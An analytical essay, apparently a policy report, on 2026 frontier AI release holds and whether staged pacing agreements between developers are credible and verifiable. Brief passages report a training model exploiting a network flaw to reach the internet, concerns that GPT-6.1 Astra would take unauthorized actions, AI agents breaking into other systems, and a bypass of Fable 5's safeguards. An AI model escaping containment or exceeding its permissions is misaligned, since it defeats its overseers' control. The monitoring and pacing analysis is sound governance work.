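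Amodei thinks that holding Claude back gained the world a few months and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. ChatGPT's lasting popularity fits his account, although nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular. Few people outside the industry knew about the delay, so it could hardly have set a public example. Anthropic ended it after a rival released a chatbot, because the arms race it had hoped to prevent had already begun.

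### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Its security team had found that the model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

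thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model other than GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. That overlooks the early Claude, and OpenAI had in fact published a small GPT-2 on the first day. He is right that the reasons were more concrete this time. OpenAI had worried about what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic could point to actual flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

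Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. Mythos Preview was large and expensive to run, and the company was struggling to meet demand for the products it already sold. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected the best models to become less available to the public because of limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety. If rivals think a developer couldn't have served a model to everyone anyway, they have less reason to see holding it back as restraint they should match.

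Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a product with stronger cybersecurity abilities for selected partners, and within days OpenAI had its own restricted-access cyber model. OpenAI could not have developed such a product in two days, and it had already started a pilot program to give defenders these tools first. Anthropic's example may have encouraged OpenAI to keep access narrow, but OpenAI's plan predated it.

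OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, to the public that spring with guardrails, and let vetted security researchers use a version with fewer guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and got results similar to those for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model this good at hacking, although the public still couldn't use GPT-5.5's full abilities.

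Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. According to *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026), Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, including those about cybersecurity, biology and AI research. The public got most of what a Mythos-class model could do, but not the abilities that had caused the delay. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same arrangement, with a guarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for vetted users. If either company copied the other, Anthropic may have copied OpenAI, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 this way.

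### What the Mythos hold cost

In October, while defending Anthropic against the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei claimed that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, he added that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is the company's own estimate, and Amodei gave it a few days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

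Amodei's four months run from February to June, so Anthropic had been holding the model for about two months before announcing it. Accounts of what happened in February differ. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic had finished training a Mythos-class model by then. A Russian report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), gives February as the planned release date. If Anthropic had only just finished training in February, some of the four months went to the testing any new model needs before it can be sold, and the sacrifice was smaller.

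People also disagree about how large the lead was. The main dispute in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* is over an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to the public version of the index and concluded that Mythos had moved the company from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. thezvi thinks it is, but adds that Claude models tend to score lower on this index than their abilities would suggest, so a narrow lead there might mean a larger one in practice.

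GPT-5.5 provides a rough check on Amodei's estimate for cybersecurity. If Anthropic had its model in February and OpenAI matched it in the spring, Anthropic led by a few months at most. That is consistent with the estimate, and it means much of the lead would have been gone by June.

Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research throughout the hold, so it gave up time alone on the market but didn't necessarily fall behind on the next model. In November, Amodei claimed more broadly, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, but thinks that at other times it doesn't, or has no choice.

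### A summer under government orders

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release because of the US government's order. According to Alberto, the order followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, who told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon both competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so its motives are unclear. Alberto thinks that letting a competitor's call shut down a released product sets a dangerous precedent. None of the economic models of release timing include the possibility that a rival responds to a launch by trying to get it reversed.

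The 18-day suspension gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity, but because of the government's request, it did not open GPT-5.6 to everyone until July 9, nine days after the restrictions on Fable 5 ended.

OpenAI therefore didn't take advantage of its rival's absence, but it might have if officials had not intervened. The episode is better evidence about government power than about restraint between competitors. The arrangement was also uncomfortable for both companies, because each depended on officials treating the other the same way.

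### OpenAI's autumn releases

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages starting September 3. A small number of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to follow within days. The subscriber version refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a working exploit. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, OpenAI planned to give vetted specialists a less restricted version through a program called Daybreak. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its safety framework.

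The first stage was too short for rivals to do much about it. The cybersecurity limits were meant to last longer, but OpenAI could still compete for nearly all of its customers.

On September 28 OpenAI stopped the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic had held back Mythos because attackers might misuse it, whereas OpenAI was worried that GPT-6.1 Astra would take unauthorized actions. Ordinary customers don't want that either, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem before release.

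OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, seven weeks after the halt. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI had shelved only the strongest model of the previous generation, GPT-6.1 Astra. The halt delayed that model by about seven weeks if GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of it. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a separate model that OpenAI would have released in November anyway, customers never got GPT-6.1 Astra.

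Rivals kept releasing models during those seven weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is a hostile roundup of reactions to Amodei's November essay, so it is not the best source for the count. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic and Google by the time GPT-6.2 Astra was ready. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores on a general ability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, and GPT-6 Astra about 57. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which put OpenAI back ahead of Google but not Anthropic. OpenAI also cut Astra's standard prices by 20%.

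Neither rival seems to have rushed to exploit OpenAI's delay. Google released the first model in its series less than three weeks after the halt, so that model must have been close to ready. Anthropic had its own reason to want a new flagship on November 9, since its shares started trading ten days later. But neither company paused its releases that October in response to OpenAI's concerns.

OpenAI kept its restrictions on hacking when it returned to the market. According to the Romanian report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came with extra filters for cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI was working to expand Daybreak. The company was evidently willing to compete on quality and price without giving everyone a less restricted hacking tool.

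### Anthropic's November hold

On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases of new frontier models, delaying some launches. The pause would last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

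The headline of that article is easy to misread because the six weeks refer to the delayed training run, not to the pause on releases, which had no announced end date. Lotz (2026) distinguishes the two in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks before this announcement, and the model still ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index when GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that the company had kept updating its top models in recent months. Anthropic was therefore holding back the successors of a leading product, which is less of a competitive disadvantage than waiting with an outdated one.

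Google's steady stream of models, which some critics contrasted with Anthropic's caution, can't have been a response to Anthropic's hold. Google released the last of these models, Gemini 4 Neon, 12 days before Amodei announced the hold. By early December, Anthropic's rivals had had little time to respond.

Amodei hopes rivals will follow. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure spreads them through the industry. In an example quoted by thezvi, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi likes this mechanism but thinks Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence also drives others to race.

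Hiring could plausibly spread a lasting practice, such as limiting dangerous functions, but it seems less suited to spreading a delay. A nine-week hold could easily be over before recruits choose an employer and the rival changes its policy in response.

### How long does a lead last?

According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the median leading model stays at the top for about seven weeks. The table compares that time with the 2026 holds.

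| What the developer held back | Length of the hold | Compared with seven weeks at the top | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, by Amodei's account | About 17 weeks | 2.4 times | General release of Fable 5, with limits |
| Mythos Preview, counted from its announcement | 9 weeks | 1.3 times | The same release |
| Fable 5, during its suspension | 18 days | 0.4 times | The government lifted its restrictions |
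| GPT-6.1 Astra | 7 weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.0 times | OpenAI released a later version |
| Anthropic's newest models | No end date | Unknown | Still on hold in early December |

A developer with a typical lead would probably lose first place if it waited as long as Anthropic did with Mythos. The comparison is rough because Epoch can rank only models it knows about, so public rankings can make leads look shorter than they are. Between February and April, for example, the strongest model may have been one that Anthropic hadn't announced.

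A company can lose first place without falling far behind. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is overtaken after seven weeks can regain the lead with its next release if it has kept developing in the meantime.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch. If Anthropic had a typical lead and withheld a model for much longer than that, attackers could probably download a similar one from another developer. Withholding a model with a larger lead, as Mythos may have had in cybersecurity, could give defenders more time.

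Amodei gives a longer estimate of the lead over Chinese models, rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is hard to reconcile with a lag of four months, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Benchmarks might overstate those models' abilities, or Amodei might be counting abilities that benchmarks don't measure. He also has a reason to emphasize how much a safety delay hurts his company, although a shorter lead would have made that case stronger.

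A developer that holds a model back may also lose more ground each week than it used to. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If rivals have sped up as much, they make as much progress during a nine-week hold in 2026 as they would have in 18 weeks the year before.

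### Rushing after a release

The clearest example of a developer rushing came after a rival released a model. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. OpenAI's Altman responded by declaring an internal "code red", pausing less important projects and moving teams to work on the company's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, Altman then said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's internal metrics less than he had feared.

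No similar account has emerged of a company hurrying because a rival was holding back a model. This fits the theory of preemption, since a rival that is openly waiting is less of a threat. A hold should even let the others take a little longer, but there is no sign that any did.

Anthropic and OpenAI published no end dates for the 2026 holds. They tied release to better safeguards or to a model's behavior, so rivals had no deadline to beat. Developers might behave differently under a release schedule with fixed dates, but the 2026 cases provide little evidence either way.

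### Why these cases can't settle the cause

Frontier developers release models so often that a rival's launch during a hold is almost inevitable. OpenAI's general releases of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were eight and then about 11 weeks apart. A company that launches a major model every ten weeks has a 90% chance of launching one in any given nine-week period. If two such companies act independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will. GPT-5.5's launch during the Mythos hold is therefore what we would expect if OpenAI had paid no attention to Anthropic.

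To tell whether holding a model back changed a rival's behavior, one would need to know when the rival had originally planned to release. Suppose OpenAI launched a model in April while Anthropic was holding one back. OpenAI could have moved the launch up from May because Anthropic was waiting, or delayed it from March out of caution. Outsiders would see an April launch in either case, and they would need OpenAI's internal schedule to know which had happened.

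Similar restrictions can also have a common cause. Several companies' models became good at hacking around the same time, and each company had its own reasons to worry about misuse. Over the summer their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, which gave all of them a reason to be more careful. The government then pressed both Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access, so the two companies might have adopted the same safeguards without either following the other.

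It would take quite a few more cases to tell whether holds make rivals release sooner. If holds made rivals release two weeks earlier, and ordinary release dates varied with a standard deviation of three weeks, researchers would need about 18 independent holds for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if they already knew every rival's usual schedule. There were about five holds in 2026, involving the same few companies, and the government was behind some of them.

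The known holds are also an uneven sample, because developers choose which ones to disclose. The Mythos case could offer a comparison, since rivals might have reacted to the hold after April 7 but presumably had less to react to before then. Outsiders learned about the first two months of the hold only in October, when Amodei was defending his company. OpenAI or Google may have held models back for just as long without mentioning it.

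## What would make a staged commitment between developers credible?

A developer that waits is relying on its rivals to wait too. That is reasonable if it would notice a breach in time to respond, and if the rival would lose something by breaking the agreement. Developers also need a reason to keep the agreement at its last stage, and at any stage worth far more than the others. The promises developers have published so far mostly fail these tests. Some of those they proposed in autumn 2026 would do better, at least as written.

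### Promises with a way out

Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies promising stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company won't deploy a model that reaches "High" ability in biology, hacking or AI research until it has dealt with the risks. At the "Critical" level the rules also apply during training, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of Critical ability in AI research is that, for several months, new generations of models take a fifth of the time to develop that they took in 2024.

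OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also includes a competitor clause, a term that relaxes a promise when rivals don't match it. The company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

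The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more broadly conditional. The company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it might lower its requirements if a rival passed the same danger level without equivalent protection. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

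That change matters most when two developers are about equally advanced. A company with a long lead gives up little by promising to wait. When two companies are nearly tied, neither has a significant lead, so under a policy like Anthropic's neither would pause, even if each would gladly have done so alongside the other.

A competitor clause could deter rivals in principle. Suppose Google were considering releasing a dangerous model without safeguards to win customers from OpenAI. If it knew that OpenAI would drop its own safeguards within days and win those customers back, it would gain very little. But OpenAI hasn't promised a fast response, or any response, because it says only that it "may" adjust its safeguards after an investigation. The clause's four conditions are sensible for safety, but they make it a weak deterrent.

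The clause works much better as an excuse than as a deterrent. Any company can trigger it by releasing a high-risk model without safeguards, even if that company never promised anything. OpenAI's looser release might then give Google DeepMind a reason to loosen its own. Only a release triggers the clause, so it doesn't cover a rival that trains in secret or uses a dangerous model only inside the company. A clause meant to deter would specify a proportionate response in advance. For example, if a rival opens a model two weeks early, the others may do the same with theirs, and everyone returns to the schedule for the next generation.

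By June 2026 Anthropic had tried another kind of condition, offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The criticism is fair, but the problem is the requirement that every rival join. A conditional promise is what two developers need if each wants to wait but fears waiting alone. If each rival is 90% likely to go along, and they decide independently, a pledge that needs five rivals has a 59% chance of taking effect, compared with 90% for one that needs a single rival. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier held by two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the smaller pledge would be worth having.

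Developers can also rewrite their policies. Karnofsky (2024) defends this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that mature risk management could take decades. He compares such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves as it finds problems. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their policies, and whether they settle the open questions, than complain about a lack of rigor.

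This seems like a good way to learn about risk, but a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know what the promise will be next year.

A staged commitment is harder to trust when the developer can change the standard it has to meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused some of its work. It also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it released Astra with limits on hacking. OpenAI may well have put proper safeguards in place first, but its rivals couldn't easily tell whether it had met its standard or changed it.

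### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a more ambitious arrangement in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions.

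The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds developers to it. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Under a shared pause, a developer that finds a danger doesn't fall behind for reporting it. But a company that does its own testing and has to stop whenever it finds something has a reason not to look very hard, which weakens the first two versions. A common auditor removes much of the problem, and only the law adds a real penalty.

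OpenAI's pause in September 2026 resembled the voluntary version of such a commitment, except that other developers did not take part. On September 20, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so stopping is now technically easy.

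Competition is harder to address. On November 30, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, Anthropic and Google would also have paused related work for those 11 days.

### Putting an evaluator inside

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition in July asked for tools to slow AI down. Amodei's first essay, in September, proposed a tool that could reveal hidden breaches. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which each company would first let in embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would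 seek a wider agreement that includes China.

The main proposals of that autumn cover different steps.

| Proposal | What it stages | Who could notice a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly, but they can check every step | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Internal use | Anthropic's staff, perhaps an evaluator | None |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Internal use | A government agency | Not yet specified |
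| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Training | Nobody chosen yet | None |
| White House accord | No particular step | Outside auditors | None in law |

Evaluators would check training pipelines as well as finished models, and they would report incidents. They couldn't fine anybody, and a company could throw them out, but rivals would quickly learn of that and could treat it as a breach without knowing what the company wanted to hide.

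Evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised, as Zvi has complained in his newsletter, thezvi. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic, worked there from August 12 to October 29 and reported on November 5. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

By those dates, a company that broke a promise on the first day of such a visit would have about 12 weeks before the report came out. A permanent evaluator could detect a breach much faster, but only with good access. If it has a 40% chance each month of noticing a hidden breach, detection takes two and a half months on average. If missing documents halve that chance, it takes five.

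Some promises, however, can be checked with only narrow access. To check a ban on using a new model for certain research, an evaluator needs a reliable log of which jobs used the model and what they were for, but not details of how the company trains its models. Such limited access seems easier to negotiate than access to everything.

### The training run that started late

Anthropic staged training when it postponed its next training run to January. The company says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then, so the delay has no fixed end. Small-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

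Amodei says in Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a real benefit if true, but a rival can learn little from it about when the run will start.

Outsiders can't check the delay directly, and the best evidence for it is still Anthropic's prospectus. That evidence is less reassuring because, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus also states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors are legally entitled to an honest account of this delay, but neither they nor rivals are legally entitled to another delay.

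*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, raises a broader doubt about whether outsiders could verify a commitment. The 1963 test-ban treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Amodei's precedent is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

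That rules out verification by satellite, but evaluators could still check. The missing original date is also easier to fix next time. Anthropic has now publicly named January, so an evaluator could at least confirm that the run didn't begin in December. If developers registered each planned start date with an evaluator beforehand, the evaluator could check a later claim of delay against it.

### Fourteen days or ninety

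Anthropic stages internal use of models that advance the frontier through a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in ability, and to let an agency extend it.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. During the wait, researchers can keep working with the old one. If the new model makes them s times as fast, a wait of W days sets them back by

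lost time = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model (s) | Lost in 14 days | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore slows developers only a little while new models add little to research, and slows them more as AI takes over the research. That is desirable in a rule meant to limit the speed of AI development, but the incentive to break it grows at the same rate. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a developer that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would gain 45 days on its rivals, nearly the seven weeks for which a top model typically keeps its lead.

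A waiting period has no last stage because it starts again with every model. It could still have an oversized stage if a developer built a model that could automate most AI research. The agency's power to extend the wait would matter most then. An extension would give the government time to examine the model, but it would also raise the reward for cheating, so the agency would need evaluators inside the developers before that model existed.

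The exemption for safety work is another problem, because much safety research also makes models more useful. Tech Trenches notes that nobody has promised to log the jobs that involve the new model, or to publish the log.

A staged commitment also has to define who counts as advancing the frontier. A follower whose new model only matches the leader's might not have to wait at all. This exemption would shrink the reward for leading, which should make the race somewhat less intense, but it would also give a leader a reason to describe its new model as a modest improvement.

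### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI prefers to stage training by ability. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI followed with a post on November 30, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The post turned Pachocki's proposal into a series of thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

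The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. OpenAI reports its logarithm, averaged over text the model hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

Those small differences have accompanied large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason step by step, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

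He lists four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress after pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small gains mean more as models approach it.

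The third weakness looks the most serious to a rival worried about cheating. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have let through nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025. A developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and improve the model by other means without breaking any rule. To address this, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it hasn't settled which ones.

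Comparing models that use different tokens is the easier problem. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one uses four-byte tokens and the other three-byte tokens. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 0.60 and looks far better. Dividing by the number of bytes per token gives 0.20 for both. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests a measure of this kind. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

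As Suleyman says, that was a special case because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test set. The set consists of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Others can't check the scores without the set, but a developer could train on the answers if it were shared widely. An evaluator could hold a common test set and run it inside each company.

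Publishing scores makes hidden progress easier to see. OpenAI's graph includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, so rivals learned something about a model they couldn't use. Zvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, though he concedes that securities law may prevent this until the company's post-listing quiet period ends on December 14.

Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One milestone he is considering is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has decided how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

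It also matters who has to reach the milestone. If each developer may pass the limit once its own monitoring is good enough, the first to build better monitors gets a head start, which rewards safety research. If everyone must wait until the whole field is ready, nobody gets a head start, but each company can leave the research to the others. OpenAI's wording is closer to the first version, which would probably produce better monitors but also strongly tempt developers to declare them good enough too early.

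### Who would punish a breach?

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would act as a gate for frontier models. If its check came before public release, breaches would be easy to see, but training and internal use would not be covered. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find problems, but they also have reason to exaggerate them and to copy what they learn.

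The White House accord of September 29 relies on the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might catch a careless company, but the accord sets no date, waiting period or threshold for any stage, and nobody can enforce it in court. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could help fill in the standards the companies agreed to develop.

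Only a law would let someone other than a rival punish a breach. Anthropic's position on legislation has grown more demanding. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to stop or discourage releases that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asked for risk assessments at the start of training, at the start of internal use and before release, and for the power to stop a model at any of these steps.

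Critics object that such rules favor large firms. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, after its recent $81 billion share offering, can easily afford government tests, evaluators and a long wait, while a lab trying to catch up must pay the same with far less money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 25% at one with $200 million.

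Amodei replies that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That exempts most small developers, but not the one about to join the leaders, which is the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear. Public funding for evaluators, or fees that rise with revenue, would address much of the cost. Neither would shorten the waiting period, and a company with little money may be less able to survive three months without progress.

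A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October, was much milder than Amodei's November essay. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A developer that used its new model a month early would have faced no consequences under that bill. Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the 60-to-90-day wait.

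## What changes when the parties are firms rather than states?

Amodei's precedent for pacing AI is a set of talks between Washington and Moscow, and much of the theory about how parties keep promises without a court comes from the study of states. Unlike states, AI companies are subject to governments that can enforce their agreements. Governments can also punish companies for making some agreements, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

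| | Rival states | Developers in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce a promise | Nobody above them | Courts and regulators |
| Whether the promise is lawful | Yes | Often doubtful |
| Number of parties | Few, and new ones are rare | A handful, and new ones can catch up quickly |
| What each can observe | Missiles and large facilities | Launches at once, training only through staff or evaluators |
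| How each can punish | Sanctions, rearming, force | Releasing its own model, or suing |
| How far ahead each looks | Decades, but governments change | The next model, or the share price |

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. Companies can join a race much faster. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and it had a model near the frontier by February 2025.

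### When power is shifting

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why two states may fight even if both know that a deal would leave them better off. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

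Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year, and each year of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10%, so the whole stream is worth 100. A war would destroy a tenth of it and give the winner the rest. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 63 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 30%, and the rising state will need to offer it only 27. The most the rising state can credibly offer today is all of this year's 10 plus that 27, which is worth 24.3 now. The total of 34.3 is less than 63, so the declining state fights.

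If a party's chance of winning were going to fall only to 66%, the best credible offer would be worth about 63.5 and the party would accept. Slow shifts in power leave room for a deal that fast shifts may rule out. This supports developing AI in small stages, provided that no single stage changes the balance of power very much.

A company that is pulling ahead can get around this problem by giving its rival shares or a long-term license, which a court will make it honor years later. Amazon, for example, is an investor in Anthropic, so it gains from Anthropic's success even where the two compete. States lack this option because they can't sell their rivals a share of their future power.

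Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that an agreement is easier to enforce when two states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose by cheating. But they will also have to live with its terms for longer, which gives each of them a reason to hold out for better ones. Suppose better terms are worth 1 a month to a party, and it loses 5 for each month without an agreement. It should hold out for at most two months if the agreement will last ten months, but could justify holding out for 20 months if it will last 100.

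Like states, developers have reason to insist on the rule that hurts them least, since a limit on pre-training and a wait before internal use would affect each company differently. Companies that expect to compete for decades could keep a pacing agreement fairly easily but might take years to settle on one.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed to a staged deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran would limit its nuclear program, and the others would lift sanctions.

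| Planned date | Iran's side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Has removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled a reactor core | Lifts the main nuclear sanctions |
| October 2023 | Seeks permanent approval of wider inspections | Lifts or moves to end further sanctions |
| October 2025 | Most limits continue | UN Security Council closes the case |
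| January 2026 | Main limit on the number of working centrifuges ends | |
| January 2031 | Limits on enrichment level and stockpile end | |

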